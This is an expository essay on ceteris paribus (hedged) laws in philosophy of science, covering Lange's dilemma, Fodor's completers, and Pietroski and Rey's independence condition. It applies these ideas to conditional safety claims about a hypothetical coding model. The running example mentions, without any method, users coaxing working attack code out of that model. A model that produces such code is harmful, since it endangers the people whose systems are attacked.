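# When a claim that holds only under stated conditions says something: ceteris paribus laws and conditional safety claims about AI models

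## The problem: a hedged claim may be false or may say nothing

*Ceteris paribus* is Latin for "other things being equal". Scientists attach the phrase, or an English one such as "if nothing interferes", to generalisations that have exceptions, like "higher demand raises prices", "birds can fly" and "a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) traces the phrase in economics to Petrus Olivi in 1295, and identifies William Petty's 1662 treatise on taxes as probably the first English publication to use it.

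A qualification of this kind is a ceteris paribus clause, or hedge. A hedged generalisation has the form "ceteris paribus, if A then B", while a strict generalisation states that all As are Bs, without exception. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1980s over whether hedged generalisations are informative. A strict generalisation rules out any A that is not a B, but a hedged one allows some such cases, and the worry is that it allows all of them. A claim is vacuous if it rules out nothing, or almost nothing, that anyone could observe.

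People who build and test AI models also rely on hedged claims. Suppose a developer announces that its software-writing language model does not give working attack code, meaning code that breaks into someone else's computer system. The claim is false, because a few users have already coaxed such code out of the model. So the developer adds a condition. It might say that the model does not give working attack code when it has no internet access and its requests are first screened by a program called an input filter. Or it might say that the model does not give such code when used as intended. Both are conditional safety claims, claims that a model does not, or cannot, do something harmful when stated conditions hold. Both may well be true. But a customer can check the settings to see whether the filter is on, and it is much less clear how to check whether a given use was intended.

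### False or empty

The standard form of this difficulty comes from Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*. Many statements that scientists accept as laws seem to be either false, because the relation they describe does not obtain, or empty, because they describe no definite relation. Lange's main example was the law of thermal expansion, according to which a metal bar of length L₀ grows by ΔL = k·L₀·ΔT when its temperature changes by ΔT, where k is a constant for the metal. The equation fails if someone hammers the bar inward at one end while it heats. One could add the condition that nobody is hammering, but one would also have to exclude a rigid casing around four of the bar's six sides, and so on. That condition would also rule out harmless hammering, such as soft blows that merely slide the bar along a frictionless surface. Adding "in the absence of other relevant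 factors" amounts to saying that the relation "holds when it holds", unless something settles which factors are relevant.

Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, applied the same dilemma to the law of demand, according to which a product's price rises when demand for it rises and supply stays constant. Without a hedge, this is very probably false. Buyers may behave irrationally en masse, sellers may not know that demand has gone up, or a natural disaster may disrupt the market. Excluding these exceptions one at a time does not help, because the list has no obvious end. Excluding them all at once with "so long as nothing interferes" may leave only the trivial claim that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

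Lange objected to accepting the first half of the dilemma and concluding that science has far fewer laws than scientists think. Scientists use these statements to explain events and to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, and an account of laws that ignored this would fit only an idealised science. He also thought the second half avoidable, because a shared practice of applying a law can give its hedge content. The developer faces much the same dilemma. The unhedged claim is false if even one user gets attack code, but if the developer can dismiss every such user with "that was not an intended use", the hedged claim gives customers nothing to rely on.

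### Kinds of hedge

A definite hedge lists the conditions it requires, so it doesn't make a claim empty. Cartwright, in *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much* (1983), gives the example of Snell's law, which relates the angle at which a ray of light meets the boundary between two transparent media to the angle at which it continues in the second. The optics textbook she uses states the law without qualification on page 21. Some 500 pages later, it adds that the law is true only for isotropic media, those whose optical properties are the same in every direction; in other media there will generally be two refracted rays. Once the law is restricted to isotropic media, it needs no hedge. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, attribute hedges of this sort to laziness, since the speaker could have stated a precise condition instead. The developer's definite hedge is "with its input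 filter on and no internet access".

An indefinite hedge, such as "used as intended", excludes every interfering factor without listing them. An interfering factor is something that prevents B even though A holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "birds can fly". One can exclude birds with broken wings, then birds with oil on their feathers, then newly hatched chicks, and there will still be birds that meet every condition on the list and cannot fly.

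The line between the two depends partly on vocabulary. Earman and colleagues point out that Lange's list of things that might disturb a heated bar looks endless only in everyday language. A physicist can rule out the hammer, the casing and everything else of the sort by requiring that no external boundary stresses act on the bar. They also distinguish two reasons why someone might fail to spell out a hedge: nobody yet knows the conditions, or no finite statement of them exists. The first calls for more research and raises no philosophical puzzle. It is an open question which reason applies to "used as intended". A developer with a precise enough usage policy might be able to replace the phrase with a list of conditions.

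Hedges also differ in what they require of other factors. *Ceteris Paribus Laws: Classification and Deconstruction* (Schurz 2002) distinguishes comparative hedges, which hold other factors constant, from exclusive hedges, which require disturbing factors to be absent. Cartwright's kitchen example is comparative: adding salt to the water at a constant altitude shortens the cooking time of potatoes, and going to a higher altitude with the same amount of salt lengthens it. Neither claim covers what happens when both salt and altitude increase. "Planets have elliptical orbits" needs an exclusive hedge, because other sizeable forces on the planet must be absent, not just constant. The law of demand needs both kinds of hedge, because supply must stay constant and there must be no price controls.

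Claims with comparative hedges can be tested by random assignment. An experimenter splits a sample at random, changes one factor in one half, and compares the halves. Apart from chance differences, random assignment balances the other factors between the halves, even if nobody knows what they are. It helps much less with exclusive hedges, because it spreads interfering factors evenly without removing them. Both of the developer's hedges are exclusive. A comparative claim about the same model would be that it gives attack code less often with the filter on than with the filter off, all else being the same.

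A claim with a definite hedge can still be false. If one user gets attack code past the filter on a machine with no internet access, the developer's definite claim is false. The claim has content because a case like this could prove it wrong.

### When the condition does not hold

A hedge turns an unconditional claim into a conditional one. The simplest kind of conditional is what logicians call the material conditional. On this reading, "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. Generalisations need this property, though it sounds odd for a single sentence. A machine running the model with the filter off should not count against a claim about machines with the filter on, and it doesn't, because the conditional is true for that machine. The problem arises when the condition never holds. If nobody ever runs the model with the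 filter on and the internet cut off, then it is true that every such run is free of attack code, but it is also true that every such run produces attack code.

A counterfactual conditional has the form "if A were the case, B would be the case", and the falsity of A is not enough to make it true. The usual way to evaluate it is to check whether B holds in the situations where A holds and that otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one. If A could not possibly hold, however, the counterfactual is true by default on the usual account. Two engineers may agree that the filter has never been on and still disagree, with evidence on both sides, about whether the model would give attack code if someone switched the filter on.

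Lange's paper illustrates the difference with two claims. All gold cubes are smaller than one cubic mile, and so are all cubes of uranium-235. Scientists treat the claim about gold as an accident and the one about uranium as a law. Physics allows a cubic mile of gold, but there isn't enough gold to make one, whereas uranium-235 would start a runaway chain reaction long before a cube reached that size. So only the uranium claim lets us predict what would happen if someone tried to build such a cube. A customer deciding whether to switch the filter on needs a claim like the one about uranium, and a record of harmless past runs, or of no runs at all, is not enough by itself to establish one.

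### Three ways of being empty

Critics call hedged generalisations empty, trivial or vacuous more or less interchangeably, but these words cover at least three different faults, and a claim can have one without the others. The classification below is this report's own and does not follow the divisions between the philosophers in the debate.

A claim may be empty because its condition is never met. Cartwright made a similar complaint that hedged laws may be true but cover only the few cases where conditions are right. Most media are anisotropic, so even the corrected version of Snell's law doesn't cover them. The developer's definite claim is empty in this way if every customer turns the filter off because it slows the service down. Read as a counterfactual, the claim may be true and well supported, but those customers still learn nothing from it about the model they are running. A claim can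 also be partly empty, as when its condition holds on one machine in ten, and one can try to quantify how much it still covers.

In other cases, nobody can say what the condition is without referring to the outcome. Earman and colleagues give the example of an oncologist who announces as a law that, ceteris paribus, smoking causes cancer. They argue that, as a statement of fact, this could only mean that a person's smoking will cause cancer unless it doesn't. Lange imagines someone who boasts of being able to run a four-minute mile and after each failure reveals another exception, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March". Listeners soon see that the boast never committed the runner to anything. The condition "used as intended" makes a safety claim equally empty if the only sign of unintended use is that the model produced attack code.

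An unfinished list of exceptions does not by itself produce this fault. Lange (2002) gives the example of the eighteenth-century British navy, in which only aristocrats became commissioned officers, apart from aristocrats' protégés, frauds, sailors who had shown unusual gallantry, "or something like that". A baker's son who became an officer with no patron, no forged papers and no record of bravery would still clearly count against the claim. We can recognise further exceptions by their likeness to the listed ones, without first checking who got a commission. A few examples of unintended use might make a developer's exceptions recognisable too, provided that other people could extend the examples in the same way.

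The remaining fault is a condition that has no bearing on the outcome. Earman and colleagues note that many white substances are safe for people to eat, and that for each dangerous one a chemist can presumably explain the danger in a way that has independent support. Nobody concludes that, ceteris paribus, white substances are safe. Readers who doubt that whiteness is a legitimate property can substitute "compounds containing hydrogen". The developer could make a similar claim by saying that the model does not give working attack code when its window has a dark background. This claim is not strictly vacuous, because customers do use dark backgrounds, anyone can see whether the background is dark before the model answers, and working attack code on a dark screen would refute it. But the claim suggests that the background affects the result, which it does not, so a customer who changed the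 colour for safety would gain nothing.

### Where the dispute came from

The problem mattered first of all for the standing of psychology. Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), held that wherever one event causes another, the two fall under a strict deterministic law. He also denied that any strict law connects mental events with physical ones or with one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, this denial amounts to rejecting the most basic goal of psychology as a science. Davidson's reason again concerned vocabulary. He thought that only physics has a set of concepts closed and comprehensive enough to remove the exceptions to its generalisations from within, while a psychologist has to borrow from another science. Philosophers who wanted to keep psychological laws therefore had to show that a law can have exceptions and still be worth stating.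 Jerry Fodor, one of them, looked to more basic sciences to fill in the conditions that the hedge leaves out.

Cartwright argued that the problem also arises in physics. She criticised the covering-law model, on which one explains an event by deducing it from laws of nature together with the circumstances. She argued that physicists know their laws are false without hedges, so on this model the unhedged laws explain nothing, and that the hedged laws do not cover most of what physicists want to explain. Yet people do explain events without a true law that covers them. Cartwright had planted camellias in composted manure that was still warm, knowing that camellias grow well in rich soil but that their roots cannot stand heat. Many died, and the heat explains why, although no true law states that camellias in hot, rich soil die, since some of them thrive. If she is right, explanation depends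 on hedged generalisations nearly everywhere, and philosophers cannot dismiss them as a weakness of the younger sciences.

The third source, Hempel's *Provisoes* (1988), is the one that people in the debate most often read in conflicting ways. In Hempel's example, a bar magnet is broken in two and the halves are hung from thin threads, close together and at the same height. The theory of magnetism leads one to expect that they will swing into a straight line. But a strong outside magnetic field or a strong draught would spoil the prediction, and the theory does not rule out either. The prediction therefore also depends on what he called a proviso, the assumption that no factors are at work in this case other than those already taken into account. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers guessed that such an assumption had failed, and they found Neptune.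 Hempel warned that scientists cannot make a general policy of blaming failures on some unspecified proviso, because a theory protected in this way would lose its power to predict or explain.

Lange credited his dilemma to this paper, though he admitted that Hempel never explicitly states it. Earman and Roberts think he was wrong to do so. In their view, Hempel's provisos are conditions for applying a theory to a particular system, not parts of its laws. Newton's second law says that the total force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration, and this needs no hedge. An astronomer who uses the law to predict the motion of a double star, counting only the gravitational pull between the two, assumes that the total force on each star equals the gravitational force from the other. This assumption concerns only those two stars, and the astronomer can state it in full. Earman, Roberts and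 Smith later added that physicists use Newton's theory to work out how small the other forces must be before they can ignore them. Physicists could not do this if the theory's laws were true only where those forces are absent.

Hempel's text mostly supports this reading. He ties each proviso to a particular application, and he calls the idea of a ceteris paribus clause "vague and elusive". Eliot (2011), in *Hempel's Provisos and Ceteris Paribus Clauses*, instead treats the two problems as parts of a single cluster, though he grants that Hempel's discussion strays from the problem of vacuity by mixing in scepticism. Hempel gives Eliot's view some support when he adds that anyone computing the total force must again assume that they have not missed any relevant influence. Moving the condition from the law to its application answers the charge that the law is empty, but someone still has to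 find out whether the condition holds.

The developer has the same choice of where to put the condition. It can include the condition in the claim, as in "Used as intended, the model does not give working attack code." Or it can make a strict claim about one precisely described configuration, with the filter on and internet access cut off, and separately assume that a given customer's machine has that configuration. If the model then gives working attack code on that machine, the developer can inspect the configuration. The claim is false if the configuration was as described; otherwise, the assumption was wrong.

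## Fodor: a more basic science can fill in the hedge

A customer can inspect a configuration only if someone can say what it should be, and people who make hedged claims often cannot state the conditions their claims depend on. Jerry Fodor thought that this is regularly true of psychologists and that it does their science no harm. He agreed with Davidson about the limits of psychology's vocabulary, but thought that a more basic science, such as neurology, could supply the missing conditions.

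In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor began from the fact that psychological generalisations work. If you know that a colleague wants to catch the 8.15 train and believes that it leaves from platform 4, you can predict where she will be standing at 8.14. A generalisation that allowed every possible outcome could not support such predictions. Fodor therefore held that these generalisations are "both hedged and informative", though he expected that explaining how they can be both would be "a long story" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The inference is not conclusive, because successful predictions show only that people know something informative about one another, and this might be no more than a sense of what to expect in most cases. Fodor's main opponent, Stephen Schiffer, took roughly that view.

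One generalisation of this kind is that a person who wants something will attempt the action she believes is the most efficient way to get it. *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology* (2007) lists some exceptions. She may expect the action to have consequences she hates more than she likes the goal. She may think herself incapable of it, get distracted, or have a severe brain haemorrhage. Psychologists can describe most of these cases in their own terms, because aversion, belief and attention belong to their subject. The haemorrhage does not, but a neurologist can explain why it stopped her. Fodor thought that any science above basic physics typically cannot explain the exceptions to its own laws, just as psychology cannot explain the haemorrhage, but he saw no reason to doubt that neurology, biochemistry or, at worst, physics could.

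### Realizers and completers

Fodor made this idea precise in *You Can Fool Some of the People All of the Time, Everything Else Being Equal* (1991). He treated mental states as functional states, which are defined by what they do. Thirst, for example, makes people look for water, think about water and accept drinks. Many physical states could have these effects, in different people or species. A physical state that makes it true on some occasion that a person is thirsty is called a realizer of thirst.

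A realizer rarely produces behaviour by itself, so Fodor defined what else it needs. Let R be a realizer of A. A further condition C is a completer of R for the outcome B if

- R and C together are strictly sufficient for B,
- R alone is not sufficient for B, and
- C alone is not sufficient for B.

Take the law that, ceteris paribus, a thirsty person drinks. Suppose Ann has a glass of water in front of her, and let R be the pattern of brain activity that realizes her thirst. Let C be everything else about her body and surroundings that is needed for R to make her drink. For instance, the nerves to her arm must be intact, and no other brain activity may be strong enough to hold her back. R and C together guarantee that she drinks, but neither does alone. If only R is given, she might have a stroke as she reaches for the glass. She could also meet all the conditions in C without being thirsty,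 and leave the glass alone.

The last line of the definition excludes conditions that would bring about B with or without A, such as a machine that forces water down Ann's throat. C must also be a genuine physical condition at the same level of description as R, as *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws* (Fischer Servi, 2005) makes explicit. Otherwise "either R is absent or Ann drinks" would count as a completer, and a sentence of the same form could be written for any outcome.

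With these terms, one can state a simple proposal about when a hedged law is true:

"Ceteris paribus, if A then B" is true if and only if every realizer R of A has a completer C such that R & C → B is a strict law.

The completer need not be present every time. When Ann has a stroke, C is missing, which is why the law needs a hedge, but R still has a completer and the law is still true. The hedged law now means that, for every physical form thirst can take, there are physical conditions in which it makes people drink. The hedge therefore no longer amounts to "unless she doesn't drink", and the law avoids the empty half of Lange's dilemma. A psychologist can assert the law without knowing what the conditions are, just as a driver can know that pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster without knowing what the engine needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still classes the hedge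 as indefinite, because Fodor's definition requires completers to exist but names none of them.

### A realizer with no completer

Schiffer considered the simple proposal in *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (1991), which appeared in the same issue of *Mind* as Fodor's paper. He rejected it because some realizers of a mental state will probably have no completer for a given outcome. For example, after an injury in infancy, a few people might have an unusual brain state that plays the role of thirst. It makes them think about water and ask for it, but its structure prevents it from causing them to drink, whatever else is going on in their bodies. This realizer has no completer for drinking, so the simple proposal makes the law about thirst false, even if every other realizer has one.

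These people also differ from someone who has a stroke on the way to the glass. Ann's thirst fails to make her drink only when a completer is missing, but theirs never makes them drink, so it is hard to describe the failure as interference with a law that otherwise holds for them. Schiffer concluded that there are no true psychological laws. In Fischer Servi's account of his view, the supposed laws of cognitive psychology describe how a mechanism works, as one might describe what a computer program does, and the hedge allows for cases where something stops the program from running properly.

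Fodor accepted the objection to the simple proposal but not the conclusion. He could hardly have denied that such realizers might exist. His defence of psychology depended on the idea that many different physical systems can be in the same mental state, and the more varied the realizers are, the more likely it is that one of them lacks a completer for some outcome. He therefore changed the condition. In the revised version, "ceteris paribus, if A then B" is true if, for every realizer R of A, either

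(a) R has a completer for B, or

(b) R has completers for sufficiently many other laws about A.

Clause (b) follows from the idea that a mental state is defined by its effects. A brain state that produced hardly any of the usual effects of thirst would not be a realizer of thirst, so if it failed to make anyone drink, that would not count against a law about thirst. A state that produces most of the effects but lacks one still counts as thirst. The people with the injury satisfy clause (b), because their thirst has other usual effects, such as making them think about water and ask for it. The law that thirsty people drink can therefore be true even though these people don't drink.

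### Thirst and salt

Mott replied in *Fodor and Ceteris Paribus Laws* (1992) that the revised condition allows absurd laws, such as the law that, ceteris paribus, a thirsty person eats salt. Mott assumed that Ann's realizer of thirst has no completer for eating salt, so it fails clause (a). But it has completers for many other laws about thirst, including the laws that thirsty people drink and that they look for water, so it satisfies clause (b). The same is true of every other realizer of thirst, so the law about salt is true under the revised condition.

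That reasoning doesn't depend on salt. Clause (b) concerns only other laws, so a proper realizer of thirst satisfies it whatever the outcome. As Fischer Servi notes, the outcome can even contradict an accepted law. "Ceteris paribus, a thirsty person does not drink" passes as easily as the claim about salt. Fodor introduced clause (b) to excuse a few odd realizers, but it doesn't limit how many can be excused.

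Silverberg's *Psychological Laws and Nonmonotonic Logic* (1996) adds the missing limit. In his version, a realizer with no completer for B must still have completers for sufficiently many other laws about A, and sufficiently many other realizers of A must have completers for B. Suppose that thirst has 100 realizers, that 98 of them have completers for drinking, and that the other two have completers for most other laws about thirst. The law about drinking is then false under the simple proposal but true under both Fodor's revised condition and Silverberg's amended one. If none of the 100 has a completer for eating salt, the law about salt is true under Fodor's condition and false under Silverberg's.

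Silverberg was not satisfied with his own amendment. He complained that "sufficiently many" is just as vague as "ceteris paribus", and Earman and Roberts share the worry. Fodor's definition doesn't settle whether 55 realizers out of 100 would be enough. It is also not obvious how to count realizers, or whether one found in a single patient should weigh as much as one found in millions of people. But "sufficiently many" is the less damaging phrase, because even without an exact threshold it is clear that 98 out of 100 is enough and that none is not. "If nothing interferes" might leave even the clearest cases undecided.

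Fischer Servi thinks the amendment does no harm but Fodor never needed it. On her reading, he assumed a network of psychological laws and asked only what makes a hedged law in that network true. The statement about salt explains nothing, fits with nothing else in psychology and has no evidence behind it, so it would never have belonged to the network. She may be right about Fodor's intentions, but her reading gives up much of what made his proposal attractive. If we must already know which hedged statements belong to the network before we apply the condition, the condition does not help us tell informative statements from empty ones.

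### Completers are too easy to find

Silverberg's amendment tightens only clause (b). But Mott's assumption that thirst has no completers for eating salt is open to doubt. A thirsty person who is convinced that salt quenches thirst will, in the right conditions, eat some. The brain state behind her conviction, together with intact nerves and so on, meets Fodor's definition of a completer, since it leads her to eat salt if she is thirsty and not otherwise. If the realizers of thirst generally have completers like this one, the law about salt satisfies clause (a), and Silverberg's change to clause (b) does not affect it.

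Mott had a separate argument that shows the same weakness in the simple proposal. Thirsty people drink, ceteris paribus. Thirsty people who believe that the water is poisoned do not drink, ceteris paribus. Any physical state that realizes this combination of thirst and belief also realizes thirst, so if the first law is true, the state has a completer for drinking. Since this holds for every realizer of the combination, the simple proposal implies that, ceteris paribus, thirsty people who believe that the water is poisoned do drink. Mott took it as obvious that two hedged laws cannot assign opposite outcomes to the same state.

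Fischer Servi disputes two of the principles behind this argument. She doubts that every psychological law can be overridden by some further mental state, since a newborn's search for the breast seems to fail only for physical reasons. This does not save the proposal, because the contradiction follows if even one law can be overridden. More importantly, she suggests that a physical state might realize a combination of mental states without realizing each of them separately, though she admits that her example of a child's conflicting desires does not prove it.

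Woodward (2002), in *There is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law*, called the major accounts of hedged laws "on their own terms, complete failures". His best-known counterexample is the statement that, ceteris paribus, all charged particles accelerate at n metres per second squared, where n can be any number. A particle with charge q and mass m, in an electric field of strength E and with no other forces on it, accelerates at qE/m, so a field of strength nm/q makes it accelerate at n. Neither a charge without the field nor the field without a charge produces this acceleration, but the two together do, so the field is a completer.

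The statement counts as true under clause (a), which requires only that a completer exist, however rare it is and whether or not anyone had it in mind. A suitable field exists for n = 10 and another for n = 1,000, so both laws come out true, although no particle can accelerate at both rates at once. Every realizer has a completer, so neither clause (b) nor Silverberg's addition to it applies.

*Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality* reports a more everyday example from Woodward, the claim that all human beings speak French. Being human is not enough to make someone speak French, but being human and growing up in a French-speaking family more or less is. The paper also reports Woodward's general point that determinism nearly guarantees a completer. If the world is deterministic and something is both A and B, the full circumstances determined that it would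 be B. Those circumstances contain a completer unless they would have made it B even without A.

A hedged law in Fodor's sense is therefore not quite empty, because it implies that A can contribute to B in some circumstances, which could be false. But that is far less than people want to know when they use a law for prediction, and the claim is very hard to refute. If a thirsty person doesn't drink, this shows only that a completer was missing on that occasion. To refute the law, one would have to show that no physical condition could complete the realizer.

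Customers can learn little from the developer's safety claim even if it is true in Fodor's sense. Suppose the model gives working attack code when people ask for it in the ordinary way, but strictly obeys a standing instruction to answer every message with a short poem about the weather. With that instruction in place, it never gives attack code. Without the instruction it does, and so would a different model that ignored the instruction. The instruction is therefore a completer, and in Fodor's sense it is true that, ceteris paribus, this model does not give working attack code. Customers who want help with their software would never use such an instruction, so the claim gives them no information about the model they are running.

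### Which completer, and how often

One remedy is to require the speaker to mean a particular completer. Hausman proposed in 1991 that "ceteris paribus" always means "other things being equal", and that the context determines which other things. When an economist claims that demand for a product rises as its price falls, the context adds the condition that the prices of other goods, and people's tastes for them, stay the same. The hedged claim is true if everything that meets both the stated condition and the one from the context has the predicted outcome. If the context picked out one electric field, the laws for n = 10 and n = 1,000 could not both be true in that context. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes Hausman's account among those that Woodward's example defeats.

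Earman and Roberts object that Hausman explains little about how the context picks out the conditions that complete a law. They find it implausible that economists could complete their laws in purely economic terms, and even less plausible that an economic context could pick out the physical conditions needed for a strict law. They also think his account requires too much, because, as Schiffer argued, no single completer is likely to cover every physically possible case. In another way they think it requires too little, since the completer might hardly ever be present in the cases for which psychologists or economists put the law forward, and the law would then be of little use to them.

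They think better of Fodor's analysis, calling it "promising" once it includes Silverberg's amendment. They say the two inspired a clause in their own account, which requires that the conditions in which a generalisation holds be present in most of its intended applications. Silverberg had counted realizers, whereas under this clause we count the cases in which people use the generalisation. A brain state found in one patient therefore matters little, however unusual its physical make-up. "Most" is still vague, but the clause rules out the claims about charged particles, because hardly any particles are in a field that accelerates them at exactly 10 metres per second squared, and no two values of n could both hold in most cases. It also rules out the developer's claim about the model that writes poems, since almost no customer would run it that way.

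## Pietroski and Rey: every exception must have an independent explanation

On Fodor's account, a thirsty woman who leaves her water untouched doesn't refute the law that thirsty people drink. A completer was missing, and nobody has to find out which. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey thought this required too little of people who assert hedged laws. In *When Other Things Aren't Equal* (1995), they proposed a test for the exceptions. Whenever A occurs without B, some fact must explain why, and that fact must also explain something else.

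Pietroski and Rey defended hedged laws because sciences other than fundamental physics seem to explain a great deal with them. Economists use the law of supply and demand, and chemists use Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. In a passage that Earman and Roberts quote, Pietroski and Rey argued that anyone who denies that these sciences state laws must either show how the sciences can explain things without laws or deny that they ever explain anything well. Pietroski and Rey found it "immensely plausible" that these sciences sometimes explain things well.

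They also doubted that scientists could generally replace a hedge with a list of conditions. Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, cites them for the view that an exact statement of a hedged regularity might have to be infinitely long. Earman and Roberts count them among the philosophers who think even fundamental physics needs hedges. If so, Pietroski and Rey had good reason to avoid a definition like Fodor's, which requires a strict law connecting the realizer and the completer with the outcome.

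Pietroski and Rey's aim was also more modest than Fodor's. They offered a sufficient condition for a hedged law to be true and not vacuous, rather than a general account of what makes such laws true. A law that fails the condition might still be defensible on other grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the condition as necessary too, which makes some of the objections to it more damaging.

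### A cheque that someone may have to cash

Pietroski and Rey compared the ceteris paribus clause to a cheque. Someone who writes a cheque hands over no money at the time, but the money has to be there when somebody cashes the cheque. Similarly, an economist who asserts a hedged law does not have to list the interfering factors in advance, but she promises that every exception has an explanation that does not depend on the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes them as adding: "If the promise cannot be kept the cheque was no good to begin with." A single exception with no such explanation therefore shows that the law was never acceptable, even if it had worked well until then.

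The comparison rests on Pietroski and Rey's view that a hedged law is true of a closed system, meaning a system considered apart from everything else that exists. Real economies and people are never closed off, so the law will sometimes fail. If the law is a good one, the things it leaves out should explain the failures.

In the form that Earman and Roberts give, "ceteris paribus, if A then B" is non-vacuously true if

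- A and B are properties that can appear in genuine laws,
- in every case of A, either B occurs or some fact other than A independently explains why it does not, alone or together with the law, and
- in at least one actual case of A, either A and the law together explain B, or some fact independently explains why B is absent.

The requirement about properties excludes artificial ones such as "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. It may also exclude properties that refer to a particular place, time or object. Requiring at least one actual case prevents a law from passing merely because A never occurs, as the claim about a filter that nobody switches on would.

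The words "together with the law" are there because an interfering factor often explains an exception only when combined with what the law predicts. If someone hammers Lange's heated bar and its length doesn't change, the hammering alone cannot explain this, because by itself it would have shortened the bar. The explanation must also include the expansion that the heat would otherwise have caused.

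Most of the work falls to the word "independently". A fact H explains the absence of B independently if H also explains some further fact, and this further fact

- does not follow, logically or by the meanings of words, from the absence of B, and
- does not depend causally on the absence of B.

Strevens gives the example of a government that prints money to pay its debts. This usually raises inflation, but it may not if people hoard the new notes at home. Suppose inflation does not rise and an economist blames hoarding. Hoarding would also explain why a house fire destroyed a fortune in new banknotes a week after they were issued, before prices had time to change. Nobody could deduce the loss of the banknotes from the inflation figures, and steady inflation did not cause it. The economist's explanation is therefore independent, and this exception does not count against the law that, ceteris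 paribus, printing money raises inflation.

Another economist defends the same law by saying that a "hidden stickiness" held inflation down. When her colleagues ask what else the stickiness explains, she says it explains why inflation did not double and why pensioners did not write to the newspapers about rising prices. But inflation could not have doubled without rising, and the pensioners kept quiet because it had not risen. If she can offer nothing better, the only evidence for the stickiness is the exception it is supposed to explain, and she has not kept the promise.

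Strictly speaking, a made-up stickiness would fail the test anyway, because only a fact can explain anything. But her colleagues can't tell directly whether the stickiness is real. By asking what else it explains, they can look for evidence of it outside the inflation figures.

### Spherical conductors

Earman and Roberts called the idea behind the proposal "promising" but argued that the conditions are not sufficient. Their counterexample is the statement that, ceteris paribus, all spherical bodies conduct electricity.

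A glass marble is spherical but does not conduct electricity, because the molecular structure of glass binds its electrons too tightly to carry a current. The same structure explains other facts about the marble, including some of its thermal properties, that neither follow from its failure to conduct nor result from it. So the marble's failure to conduct has an independent explanation, as does that of every rubber ball and wooden bead. Physicists use both "spherical" and "conducts electricity" in stating laws, and the marble is the one actual case that the conditions require. The statement that spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal, therefore meets the conditions, although a body's shape has nothing to do with whether its material conducts.

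The same problem arises if we replace "spherical" with "owned by a dentist" or "heavier than one kilogram", because the molecular structure of each non-conductor explains the exception just as well. Pietroski and Rey require an explanation of why B is absent, but they don't require A to help bring B about. Fodor's definition is stricter here, since being made of copper cannot be a completer for "spherical" when copper conducts in any shape.

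A defender might try to exclude the spheres with a stronger version of the last condition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's simplified wording, the hedged law itself must explain at least something, and the statement about spheres doesn't seem to explain anything. A physicist would say that a copper ball conducts because it is made of copper. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on our already knowing that shape makes no difference. Pietroski and Rey took the notion of explanation for granted, so their conditions would not help scientists who disagreed about whether A was relevant. An astrologer might well say that the position of Mars explains a client's bad temper, and so claim to meet the condition.

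Earman and Roberts used the example to argue that Pietroski and Rey had failed to save hedged laws from triviality. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the example can also be read as showing that a statement may pass even though A and B are connected only by accident. The second reading fits better. The statement about spheres could in principle be false, since a single marble that failed to conduct for no independent reason would refute it. But the failure would be due to something about that marble's material, and we would learn nothing about spheres from it.

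### Schurz's proof that the account is almost vacuous

Gerhard Schurz, who distinguished comparative from exclusive hedges, proved in 2001 that examples like this one are easy to construct for almost any pair of properties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports his result, a hedged law in Pietroski and Rey's sense is equivalent to the claim that, for every A, some further circumstance determines by strict law whether it is also a B, so that either all As in that circumstance are Bs or none are. It must also be possible to identify the circumstance independently of the outcome it explains.

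We can see roughly why by reading "explains" strictly, so that a fact explains an outcome only if, given A, it guarantees that outcome. When an A is not a B, as with the marble, Pietroski and Rey require a fact that explains why. On the strict reading, this fact is a circumstance in which no A is a B. When an A is a B, as with a copper ball, any explanation must include a further circumstance in which every A is a B, since A alone does not guarantee B. In both cases, something besides A determines the outcome.

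The argument also works in reverse, and the reverse version undermines the account. Suppose all we know about conduction is that, in every body, some cause determines whether it occurs, and that each of these causes explains other things too. Let A be any suitable property, such as being spherical. Every spherical body that does not conduct has a cause for not conducting that also explains other things, so every exception has an independent explanation. The hedged law that spherical bodies conduct therefore meets the requirement, although we never had to check whether they conduct more often than other bodies or whether their shape contributes anything.

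Schurz's proof does not cover properties that by themselves guarantee B or its absence. If A alone ensured that B never occurred, the hedged law would be false, because A would explain the exceptions and Pietroski and Rey require some other fact to explain them. The law would also be false if some exceptions had no cause, or had causes that explained nothing else. The account is therefore almost, but not completely, vacuous. The law's remaining content is mostly the claim that B's presence and absence have identifiable causes.

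Since the claim treats B and its absence alike, a law and its opposite can usually both pass. Take the statement that, ceteris paribus, spherical bodies are electrical insulators. The copper ball is now the exception, and its loosely bound electrons explain both why it conducts electricity and why it conducts heat so well. Every other conducting sphere has a similar explanation, so this statement passes too. A person who accepted both statements would not know whether to expect the next sphere to conduct electricity.

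### A kangaroo on the right

Schurz's example is the law that, ceteris paribus, if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo. A woman in central London looks to her right and sees a bus, because a bus is there and a kangaroo is not. The bus also explains why the pavement beside it is in shadow, which neither follows from nor is caused by her failure to see a kangaroo. Almost every other case in which someone looks to the right and sees no kangaroo can be explained in a similar way. The law therefore passes the test, even though hardly anyone who looks to the right sees a kangaroo.

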